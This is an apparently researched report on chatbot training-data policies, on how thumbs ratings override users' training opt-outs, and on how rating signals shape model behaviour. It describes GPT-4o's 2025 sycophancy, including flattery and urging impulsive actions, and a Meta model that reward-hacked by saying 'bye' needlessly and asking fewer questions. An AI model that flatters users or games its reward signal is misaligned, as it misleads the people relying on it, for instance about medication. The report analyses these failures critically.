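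The pre-set switch may have influenced Anthropic's users more than the pre-set answer influenced the experiment's participants. Many people approve of organ donation, so a high proportion agree even when no answer is pre-set, and a pre-set "yes" can add few more. People may be less keen to let a company keep their conversations for five years. The pop-up also interrupted users while they were using a product, whereas the participants had nothing to do but answer.

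King and colleagues expect most users not to opt out "unless clearly prompted or the barrier to do so is low". Anthropic's pop-up met both conditions, so more people probably refused than if the switch had been hidden in a menu. Anthropic gives no refusal rate in its announcement or its log of changes. Even a published rate would be hard to interpret without a comparison group that saw the same pop-up with the switch initially set to off, which Anthropic could easily have included.

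### The FTC's warning about quiet changes

Eighteen months before the announcement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had warned companies about loosening their privacy terms to obtain data for AI, in a blog post titled *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (2024). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could Be Unfair* (2024) summarises the reasoning. Companies need ever more data to develop AI and can get it from their own users, but they have already made those users promises.

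The FTC was concerned about companies that tell people about such a change only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms or privacy policy. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) quotes this passage and interprets the rules as requiring people's affirmative consent for any important change that applies to data a company already holds. This is a law firm's interpretation, but the FTC had recently brought a similar case. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Action Against 1Health.io* (2023) describes the case, which was against a genetic testing company that had retroactively changed its policy on sharing sensitive data. The FTC alleged that the change was unfair because it was important enough to require further steps to notify customers or get their consent.

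Anthropic's change mostly avoids both problems. It was public, and it did not apply to old chats unless users resumed them. But resumed chats can contain messages that people wrote when Anthropic was still promising not to train on them. Anthropic could reply that users accepted the new terms before resuming those chats. Whether that is affirmative consent again depends on the training switch, since someone who pressed "Accept" without touching it took no separate step to agree to training. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by training only on messages written after users accepted the terms.

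VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the FTC's strong language welcome but late. Enforcement has also been limited. King and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the FTC had acted against three companies that trained AI systems on personal information, making them delete the data and the algorithms, but had not yet acted against a large developer of language models over privacy.

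The FTC has since removed at least three of its older posts about AI, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. Neither that article nor Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* names the warning about changed terms among the removed posts. Removing that warning would not change the law behind it, which bans unfair and deceptive practices in general.

### Changes since October 2025

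Anthropic has revised its terms several times since, without announcing another change to the default for training.

| In force from | Document | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | Privacy policy | Later start date for the new terms; clearer wording on how Anthropic contacts users and promotes its services |
| 12 January 2026 | Privacy policy | Link to a health data policy for users in some US states who connect health apps; regional sections merged |
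| 8 July 2026 | Privacy policy | Data from connected apps and longer tasks; checks of age or identity; data from research studies |
| 12 November 2026 | Usage policy | Ban on sustained, needless abuse of Claude; revised rules on deceptive campaigns and high-risk uses |

PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) called the July revision the most substantive since September 2025. The revision matters for training mainly because of the connected apps. When Claude works through someone's email or files, a chat may contain far more than the user typed, including what other people wrote. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) describes the November revision as concerning what people may do with Claude rather than how Anthropic may use their chats.

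In its summary of the July revision, Anthropic wrote that its products had evolved but its commitments had not, and it listed users' control over training among those commitments. Users could decide about training both before and after the 2025 change, so that part is accurate. However, the summary omits that Anthropic gave up its promise not to train on the chats of users who never made a decision.

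The setting still worked the same way in November 2026, according to a guide by Zon.it. The guide advises anyone who still sees the pop-up to turn off the switch before pressing "Accept", and to check the privacy settings afterwards instead of asking Claude whether it is training on the chat.

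## What pressing thumbs up or down permits

A user who has turned off training can still send a conversation into training by rating a reply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all make this exception in some form. They differ in how much text they collect with the rating and in how much they explain.

Suppose the user with the blood test had turned the training switch off. The chatbot advises seeing a doctor before stopping the medication, and the user presses thumbs down. Without that click, the company would have kept the chat out of training, apart from the exceptions for safety work and anonymised data.

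### OpenAI and Anthropic take the whole conversation

If people who have opted out at OpenAI give feedback, OpenAI may still train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". In ChatGPT, the thumbs down would therefore allow training on the question, the test results and anything else in the same chat, such as an earlier remark about drinking. The wording doesn't exclude messages sent after the click, so if the user went on to ask about depression in that chat, those messages would be covered too.

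OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. It does not say in this rule how long it keeps rated chats, who reads them, or whether it unlinks them from the user. Rating a chat presumably also lets staff read it to improve models, which opting out normally prevents, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

King and colleagues mark user feedback only for Anthropic and Google in the Stanford study's table of training sources. The table is at best incomplete, because OpenAI's help page claims the right to train on rated conversations. That rule was probably already in place when the researchers collected their documents in May 2025, since *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) quotes nearly the same sentence from an OpenAI page that it dates to 2024. The table could be right in the narrow sense that OpenAI doesn't mention training on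 the click itself, but the conversation is what matters to someone who has opted out.

Anthropic says that when a Claude user presses either thumb, it stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. After removing the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, it may use the conversation for research, to study user behaviour or to train models. It promises not to combine the feedback with the user's other chats.

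Anthropic also leaves out raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive. If Claude had fetched the blood test from Drive, Anthropic would leave out the file. But the user uploaded it, so Anthropic includes the file and presumably any values that Claude repeated in its reply.

In the feedback passage of its help page, Anthropic makes no exception for people who have opted out of training, though it does not state outright on the page that a rating overrides that choice. Wheeler understood the 2025 terms to mean that Anthropic may still process rated content after a user opts out. Rating a response also cancels the shorter retention period that comes with opting out.

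### Google takes the last 24 hours

Google collects the most. If a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google takes the feedback, "the last 24 hours of your chats" and any content in them, including uploads and data from connected apps. If the user had asked Gemini for help with a resignation letter in the morning and about the blood test in a separate chat that afternoon, a thumbs down on the medication reply could give Google both chats. Google doesn't say whether it means only the chat that the user rated.

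When Keep Activity is off, Gemini can't access Gmail, but on Android phones it can still work with the Phone, Messages and WhatsApp apps. If the user had asked Gemini to text a relative about the test results, the data Google collects could include that message.

The same exception applies to recordings. Someone who has declined to let Google train on audio, video and shared screens from Gemini Live can still release them by sending feedback.

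Google explains more clearly than the other developers what happens after a user rates a response. Specially trained teams review the feedback and the accompanying chats. Google says this review is necessary to find and fix the problems people report, and that the law sometimes requires it. Google keeps the reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. When Keep Activity is off, it keeps unrated chats for only 72 hours.

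### xAI and Meta explain less

The rules for Grok are spread across documents with different company names because Elon Musk renamed the business again in October 2026 (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). In a privacy policy that it has since replaced, xAI (2024) counted thumbs up and down as feedback, which it might collect even from people who had opted out of training. On its 2025 help page, the company also reserves the right to train on feedback that someone gives after opting out.

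Neither document makes clear whether permission to train on a rating covers the conversation too. A Grok user who presses thumbs down on the medication reply therefore can't tell whether xAI may train on the blood test. Training on a rating requires the rated text, so the permission probably covers at least part of the conversation.

Under its newest terms, SpaceXSI also takes over all rights in users' "Feedback" and may use it "for any purpose whatsoever". The definition covers suggestions, recommendations and other feedback but doesn't mention thumbs ratings. The *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes a version of the privacy policy that gives a thumbs rating as an example of feedback as the terms use the word. The clause probably covers the click and any written explanation but not the conversation, which the terms treat separately as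 "User Content".

Meta differs because King and colleagues found no clear opt-out there for a rating to override. When a business uses Meta's AI to answer its customers, Meta may use their messages and feedback to improve its AI (Meta, 2025). That page describes no opt-out, de-linking or retention period. If the user asked the medication question to a pharmacy's automated assistant running on Meta's AI, Meta could use the messages with or without a rating. For the Meta AI chatbot, Han and colleagues' training on users' heart reactions is better evidence than the policies.

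| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (chats with businesses) | xAI, now SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rating lets in | Entire conversation | Entire conversation, without raw connector content | Last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and connected-app data | Feedback; messages are usable anyway | Feedback; conversation not mentioned |
| Overrides a refusal | Yes | Yes, according to Wheeler | Yes | No opt-out described | Yes |
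| De-linked | Not stated | Yes, before use | Yes, once reviewed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who reads it | Not stated | Not stated | Specially trained teams | Not stated | Not stated for rated chats |
| Kept for | Not stated | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years | Not stated | Not stated |

### Ratings on business accounts

A thumbs up or down can also remove a business account's default protection from training. Anthropic does not train on content from Claude for Work or its API by default, but if someone rates a reply, it may train on the chat. It stores the rated conversation for up to five years and de-links it from the user and the customer. A hospital employee who rates a reply about a patient's medication could therefore allow Anthropic to train on a chat that the hospital expected to be excluded.

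Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this by turning off the "Rate chats" setting. Until they do, any employee who rates a chat can make the decision for the whole organisation. Anthropic mentions no such setting for consumer accounts, whose users can prevent this only by not rating chats.

In OpenAI's Playground, a web page where developers try out its models, feedback is off by default and an owner of the organisation must enable it, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. A developer who presses thumbs down can then choose to share the feedback along with the conversation up to that point, including files. OpenAI therefore needs permission from both the owner and the person who clicks. Organisations whose agreement with OpenAI rules out any data retention can't enable the feature.

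In its general explanation of model training, OpenAI does not say whether a thumbs down in a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise workspace changes the default there. Google refers people with work and school accounts to separate terms.

Businesses that share data may get free usage in return. OpenAI gives some API customers up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models, and up to ten million on its smaller ones, for sharing their inputs and outputs. SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* mention free credits for business customers who agree to training on their data, but don't explain what happens to ratings. Consumers get nothing comparable for rating replies.

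### Private chats and choices between two replies

The companies' rules for private modes conflict with their rules for ratings, and they mostly don't say which applies when a user rates a private chat. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to use private chats to improve their chatbots, but their rules on feedback make no exception for those chats. xAI doesn't mention ratings in its promise for Private Chat.

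Google's wording is the hardest to follow. Google says it does not train on temporary chats. In the next sentence, it promises the same for ordinary chats with Keep Activity off, but only "if you don't submit feedback". The first promise has no such condition, so temporary chats seem to be exempt from training even if the user rates a reply. But Google also says it needs to retain both kinds of chat partly to process feedback, and a temporary chat might be among the last 24 hours of chats that it collects when the user rates something else.

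The unqualified promise should probably take precedence in each case, because it is why people choose a private mode. Someone who asks about a blood test in a temporary chat would still be wise to avoid pressing thumbs up or down.

Chatbots also ask users which of two replies is better. Mireshghallah and Li argue that answering triggers data collection too, and include a ChatGPT screenshot as an example. OpenAI gives thumbs as just one example of feedback, so a choice between two replies plausibly counts, although its help page doesn't mention such choices. Anthropic's rule refers only to the thumbs button.

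Choosing between two replies is a weaker sign of consent than pressing thumbs down, because users decide when to press a thumb but the company decides when to show two replies. Suppose ChatGPT offers one reply that says to see a doctor and another that first lists the effects of stopping suddenly. The user may pick the second only to continue the conversation, without wanting to send OpenAI an opinion or the blood test results in the chat.

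### Deleting a rated chat

Deleting a chat after rating it helps only if the company hasn't already made a separate copy. Google keeps the reviewed copy of a rated chat after the user deletes the original, as it does with other reviewed chats. A user with Keep Activity off has even less control, because the chat never appears in their history.

Deletion at OpenAI doesn't cover chats that it has already de-identified. OpenAI doesn't say whether it makes a de-identified copy when someone rates a reply, so it's unclear whether deleting a rated chat removes every copy. Mireshghallah and Li list feedback among the data at Anthropic that deletion does not remove. They say Anthropic keeps it for ten years, twice the period currently given on its help page.

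De-linking makes it harder for company staff to see whose chat they are reading, but it may leave the company unable to find the copy when the user asks for it back.

Meta offers the simplest deletion, at least in chats with businesses. Typing "/reset-ai" deletes the current conversation for the customer, the business and Meta.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say in their feedback rules whether removing a thumbs down also withdraws the permission it gave. A safer way to complain about a reply is to ask the question again in a new chat, without the name or the test results, and rate the answer there. With Gemini, the user would also have to wait until the original chat was more than 24 hours old.

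### Whether the exception is fair

Mireshghallah and Li say that companies "exploit feedback mechanisms to bypass privacy protections". They find OpenAI's rule particularly deceptive, because "a simple evaluative gesture grants comprehensive training rights". On this view the exception undermines the opt-out, because someone who deliberately refused training in the settings can reverse that choice for a whole conversation with a single tap when annoyed at the chatbot.

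They overstate the reversal when they write that it overrides all other privacy settings. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a rating affects one conversation, and the refusal still applies to the rest. The hearts that Han and colleagues counted suggest that ratings are also rare. But people don't rate replies at random, and they may be especially likely to press thumbs down when the answer matters to them, as it does with medication.

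One defence of using ratings is that nobody has to give them. Anthropic took this view in an earlier policy, *Data input controls and audit*, which states that users who send feedback have "explicitly given us permission by reporting the data to us". ABC News described the rule in similar terms in 2024.

That defence was more convincing when Anthropic trained only on the chats of people who agreed. A thumbs up was then a small opt-in from someone who had never answered whether Anthropic could train on their chats. Now Anthropic asks every consumer, and the same click can come from a person who has said no. That answer is better evidence of what the person wants than the click is. The defence also assumes that people know what they are sending when they click.

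A better argument for collecting the conversation is that the click comes without a reason, and someone has to see the blood test to check whether the chatbot misread it. If it did, the user probably wants someone at the company to look at the chat, even if they refused to let it be used for training. A rule that barred the company from reading rated chats would make such complaints pointless.

But this justifies less than the companies claim. The people investigating a complaint need the exchange the user rated and whatever it depends on. They don't need a resignation letter from the same morning, so Google's 24-hour rule is the hardest to defend. Investigating a complaint also doesn't require training on the chat. A company could read it, fix the problem and count the thumbs down in its statistics while still respecting the user's refusal to have it used for training.

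The legal grounds that two of the companies cite in Europe are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a rating is permission. Google lists feedback among the data it uses to develop its machine learning under "legitimate interests" rather than consent. In its privacy addendum for Europe, xAI (2025) also relies on legitimate interests to train on feedback, and tells people who object to use the settings. Yet according to its help page, xAI may still train on feedback that someone gives after opting out in the settings.

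The companies could avoid most of this dispute by asking users, after they click, whether to send only the rating, send the chat so that someone can investigate, or also allow training on the chat. OpenAI already lets developers in the Playground choose whether to share the conversation, so it could presumably give ChatGPT users a choice too.

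## What companies say ratings do to the model

A company may have permission to train on ratings without having done so. Anthropic, for example, lists training as only one of several possible uses, so it could study ratings without training on them. Its phrase "train our AI models" is also broad enough to cover a safety filter as well as Claude. Only a company's statement that it used ratings as a reward signal for a particular model can show that they made some kinds of reply more likely.

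In spring 2025, after withdrawing an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI made the fullest company statement about how user ratings affect a model. Researchers at Meta have published more detailed experiments, including one that varied the weight given to users' reactions in training.

### The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times over the following year, mainly to change its personality and make it more helpful. It rolled out another update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

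The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when that wasn't good for them. It flattered them and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

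OpenAI published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described its general practice of teaching its models to apply its written principles "by incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". OpenAI thus says that it uses these signals, not just that it may, but it doesn't explain how.

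In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the GPT-4o update had "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", namely thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. So users' clicks helped determine which replies training made more likely in this version of the model.

It is less certain how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so OpenAI thought the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI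 had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI named the thumbs buttons as one of several possible causes of the model's sycophancy. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) was less cautious, reporting that the problem "seemed to stem from" them. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train a version with every change except the rating signal and compare it with the full update. Its account includes no such comparison.

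Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used thumbs data in this way, after collecting it for a couple of years. OpenAI didn't confirm that it was the first time. It said the signal "is often useful", which suggests earlier experience, and in its first explanation it presented learning from thumbs ratings as normal practice. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used ratings less directly, for instance to choose examples for fine-tuning, and this was the first time it had turned them into a separate reward signal.

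### How a rating signal can tip the balance

An extra reward signal can change what a model learns. Suppose the user with the blood test asks whether to stop taking a medication, and the model in training writes two replies. Reply A is candid and tells the user not to stop before seeing a doctor. Reply B is agreeable and says stopping sounds reasonable, since the user knows their own body best.

The primary signal gives reply A a score of 0.8 and reply B a score of 0.6. A second signal, which has learned from thumbs ratings, gives reply A only 0.3 and reply B 0.7. Training adds the two signals together, with a weight *w* that sets how much the ratings count:

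$$\text{total} = \text{primary} + w \times \text{rating}$$

Reply A's total is 0.8 + 0.3*w* and reply B's is 0.6 + 0.7*w*. Reply B therefore wins when 0.4*w* is greater than 0.2, which means *w* is greater than 0.5.

| Weight on ratings (*w*) | Reply A, candid | Reply B, agreeable | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.775 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 1.025 | 1.125 | B |

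The primary signal still gives the candid reply a higher score at every weight, but at a weight of 0.75 it no longer determines the outcome, and training starts to make agreeable replies more likely. This is one way to understand OpenAI's statement that the changes "weakened the influence" of its primary signal.

The tipping point also depends on how far apart the primary scores are. If reply B scored 0.76 on the primary signal instead of 0.6, a weight just above 0.1 would be enough. Ratings can therefore have the most influence when the other signals score replies almost equally, for instance when the replies differ in how warmly they praise someone's business plan.

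The same arithmetic shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. With a weight of 0.3, reply A still leads by 0.89 to 0.81. Suppose another change to training adds 0.1 to the scores of agreeable replies. On its own, that change also leaves reply A ahead, by 0.80 to 0.70. With both changes, reply B wins by 0.91 to 0.89. This could happen at OpenAI, which often tests small adjustments to training independently before combining them into one update. The scores are made up, and OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

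### Why OpenAI launched the update anyway

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too nice to well-meaning ones.

The clearest warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried more about the change in tone and style, and the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no pre-launch evaluation for it. The company chose the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong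 call".

The A/B test was a particularly weak check on the new reward signal because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, which are also one of the measures it uses in A/B tests. If people tend to approve of agreeable replies, training on their ratings rewards such replies, and the same tendency then improves the model's test results. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail.

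The company promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give testers' judgements more weight and add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

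None of these promises rules out using thumbs ratings as a reward signal. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't say how it would measure this. Three months later, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback", again without describing the change. OpenAI may have dropped the rating signal, lowered its weight or balanced it with something else. Its help pages in 2026 still allow training on rated conversations, so a thumbs up may well still be a reward signal in newer models, but permission to train on these conversations doesn't confirm that OpenAI uses the ratings this way.

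### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta ran a kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. They trained three versions of a model with the same method, changing only the weight on predicted heart reactions. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They then randomly assigned users of the live Meta AI chatbot to one of the versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

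| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

As in the invented example, the model earned more hearts and scored lower on helpfulness as the weight on users' reactions rose. The weights aren't directly comparable with *w*, because each of Meta's reward signals scored replies to its own set of prompts. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the moderate and aggressive versions. The paper's introduction describes an increase in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

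The increases are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, because hearts are rare. Users gave hearts to about 1,000 of every million replies from the baseline version, compared with about 1,280 for the aggressive version. The moderate version's result is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from an increase of under 1% to one of nearly 19%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and leave many hearts.

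The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, although their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

The aggressive version also began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving. Users often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the model wished them well and said bye. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Both versions rewarded for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

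Asking fewer follow-up questions could make the reply to the medication question worse. A good reply might begin by asking which medication the user takes and whether a doctor has seen the results. A model that has learned to get heart reactions might instead offer encouragement and wish the user a lovely day.

Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a healthy balance. They suggested rewarding the model for predicted hearts only when its reply also scores well on helpfulness, which should discourage needless goodbyes, but they left this to future work.

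Meta's team also found a use for ratings other than as a reward in training. For ten earlier models, none of which Meta had trained directly to earn hearts, the team compared the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Meta could therefore use the score to block a new version that was likely to earn fewer hearts.

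### Why another Meta team kept clicks out of reinforcement learning

Nie and colleagues, who trained the models behind Meta's AI characters, concluded that models predicting users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They gave four reasons, which help explain how an honest thumbs up can teach the wrong lesson:

- People often skip rating a clarifying question and put a thumbs up on the final answer. The prediction then favours long answers over asking for missing information.
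- They tend to react at the end of a conversation, when there are a lot of thanks and compliments. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- Some kinds of conversation get far more positive reactions than others. A reward model can score well by recognising a romantic role-play instead of judging the reply.
- A user's mood carries over from earlier messages. The reward model can pick up on that mood and neglect the latest reply.

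These problems can arise even when users are careful and honest. Someone who gives a thumbs up to "You're welcome, good night!" at the end of a helpful conversation may mean to rate the whole conversation, but the training data links the rating only to that message.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about how the team used the predictions. One passage describes the reward as a combination of annotators' preferences and predicted user behaviour. In later passages, the team uses the predictions only to select replies for fine-tuning. These passages are more specific, so they probably describe what the team ended up doing. Either way, predicted thumbs ratings influenced the models. A company could truthfully say that it doesn't use ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning while using them to choose the replies that its next model imitates.

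The team's main goal was engagement, which it measured in two ways. "Breadth" is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and "depth" is how much they use them if they use them at all. After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared eight new versions with their predecessors in live tests, typically giving each version to 10% of users. Seven of the eight improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

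The exception, version 12, shows the danger of trusting a reward model too much. One reward model, trained on conversations with real users, scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. Another, trained on Meta's internal test conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had improved version 12's scores from one reward model without making it more engaging to people. The new version also used far more emojis.

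Afterwards, the team treated a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign. The reward models in this comparison learned from annotators' choices, so the failure isn't direct evidence against thumbs ratings, but the team cited it as one reason not to reward predicted clicks directly.

### Learning from what users write next

Ratings are too rare to be the only way to learn from users. The follow-up messages people write anyway are a much larger source of feedback.

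Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. In 26.51%, the user tried again with some feedback, such as clarifying the request or asking for more detail. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of users' messages were of this kind. These rates come from a different chatbot and count users' messages instead of replies, so they can't be compared precisely with hearts, but the gap is very large.

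The team, mostly from Meta, used this feedback in two ways. When a user asked for changes, a model rewrote its earlier reply accordingly, and the team trained it to prefer the rewritten reply to the original. For requests without useful feedback, a language model summarised the user's preferences from past conversations. The model being trained wrote 64 replies to each request, and a reward model used that summary to pick the best and worst.

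Suppose the user with the blood test replies, "My doctor is away until Monday. What happens if I skip it until then?" A system like this could treat that message as a sign that the first answer was incomplete. It would then produce a better answer and learn from the difference between the two, without the user pressing a button.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, the version trained with preference summaries won 77.9% of comparisons after a correction for reply length. Training on feedback about mistakes also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8, though the feedback came from simulated users.

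Jin and colleagues worked with a small open model, not a live product, so the paper doesn't show that Meta AI learns this way. To avoid training on ChatGPT's replies, the team also replaced them with replies that Meta's Llama model wrote to fit the surrounding conversation. As a result, a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer ended up attached to a different answer.

A company that adopted this method would need permission to train on conversations but no separate permission for ratings. People who avoid the thumbs buttons could still influence the model through their replies, unless they had opted out of training.

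### xAI, Anthropic and Google

xAI has described its reward signals in some detail for one model. For xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company used other AI models as reward models to judge qualities such as style, personality and helpfulness. These are hard to score automatically because, unlike a sum, they have no answer to check. Thumbs ratings are not mentioned in this description.

xAI still involved users in testing the model. From 1 to 14 November 2025, before the official launch, it gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of people on its website, its apps and X, in what it calls a "silent rollout". In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new model beat the previous one 64.78% of the time. xAI doesn't specify whether users or an AI judge chose between the replies, so the figure may not reflect people's ratings.

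According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, xAI's sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the version that doesn't. The Decoder suggests that training for emotional intelligence may have made the model more eager to please. If so, rewarding warmth can make a model sycophantic, whether people or AI models do the judging. But xAI changed many things between the two models, so the scores can't isolate the cause.

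Descriptions of newer Grok models are vaguer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* both mention reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". The human signals could be thumbs ratings from users, rankings by paid annotators or both. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI also trained on anonymised workflow data from Cursor, a tool for programmers. This data could contain implicit signals, such as whether a programmer kept or deleted the model's code, but the company describes it only in general terms.

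Anthropic's and Google's rules on feedback are also permissions. A thumbs down in Gemini might lead a reviewer to suggest a better reply, which a later model could learn from. The effect would then come from that reply, not from a reward signal based on the click. Neither rule gives users details like those OpenAI gave about GPT-4o, such as which model learned from ratings and how they changed its behavior.

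### Promises not to optimise for engagement

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its goal for ChatGPT "isn't to hold your attention". It said that instead of measuring success by "time spent or clicks", it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked.

This statement gives very little information about ratings. In this context, "click" more likely refers to general activity in the product than to a thumbs up. The statement is also about how OpenAI measures success, which isn't necessarily what it rewards in training. The most relevant passage comes later in the same post, where OpenAI writes that it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". "Not just" suggests that whether users like the answer still counts to some degree.

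In Han and colleagues' experiment, rewarding hearts made the model ask fewer questions and end conversations sooner, the opposite of what a company trying to maximise time spent would want. A company could therefore keep its promise about time and still train a model to seek approval.

Ratings can also stand in for another kind of engagement, whether people come back, which is partly why Han and colleagues chose hearts. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is close to what Nie and colleagues call engagement breadth, so by Meta's definition OpenAI does monitor engagement. OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable when someone comes back for help with their lab results, but less convincing when they come back because the chatbot always agrees with them. A return rate counts both in the same way.

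Semafor reported that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement" with the GPT-4o update. The newsletter Interconnects described OpenAI's A/B tests as measuring "engagement time", but OpenAI's own term was "usage patterns", which might not include time. The charge is fairest as a criticism of the decision to launch, since OpenAI released the update because users in the tests liked it, even though its own testers had doubts. OpenAI's account doesn't show that training rewarded the model for keeping people in conversation.

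Figures on growing use don't show what a company rewards in training either. PYMNTS's *Meta's AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* reported double-digit growth in sessions per user after Meta AI switched to a new model, Muse Spark. People may have come back more often because the answers were better, the tone was friendlier, or Meta had trained the model to bring them back.

A promise from OpenAI would cover ratings only if it mentioned them. The company could say whether it still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, how it limits their weight, and whether it also uses them to choose between model versions before a launch.

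## What training-data summaries and model reports reveal

California and the European Union now require AI developers to publish a description of the data they train on. These descriptions are supposed to cover what a company did, whereas a privacy policy mostly covers what it may do with people's chats. They could therefore show that a company trained on users' ratings, but neither law specifically requires developers to disclose this.

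### What the California law requires

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013, Civil Code section 3111) applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that people in California can use. Developers had to post documentation on their websites by 1 January 2026, including a "high-level summary" of the training datasets, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The summary must cover twelve items, such as where the data came from and how much there is, but none of them mentions conversations or ratings.

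The closest item covers types of data. If a dataset has labels, the developer must disclose "the types of labels used". A company that trained on users' heart reactions, as Han and colleagues did, should arguably list user reactions among its labels. But it could also write "human feedback" and call that a high-level summary. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that neither the law nor any official guidance defines how much detail such a summary needs.

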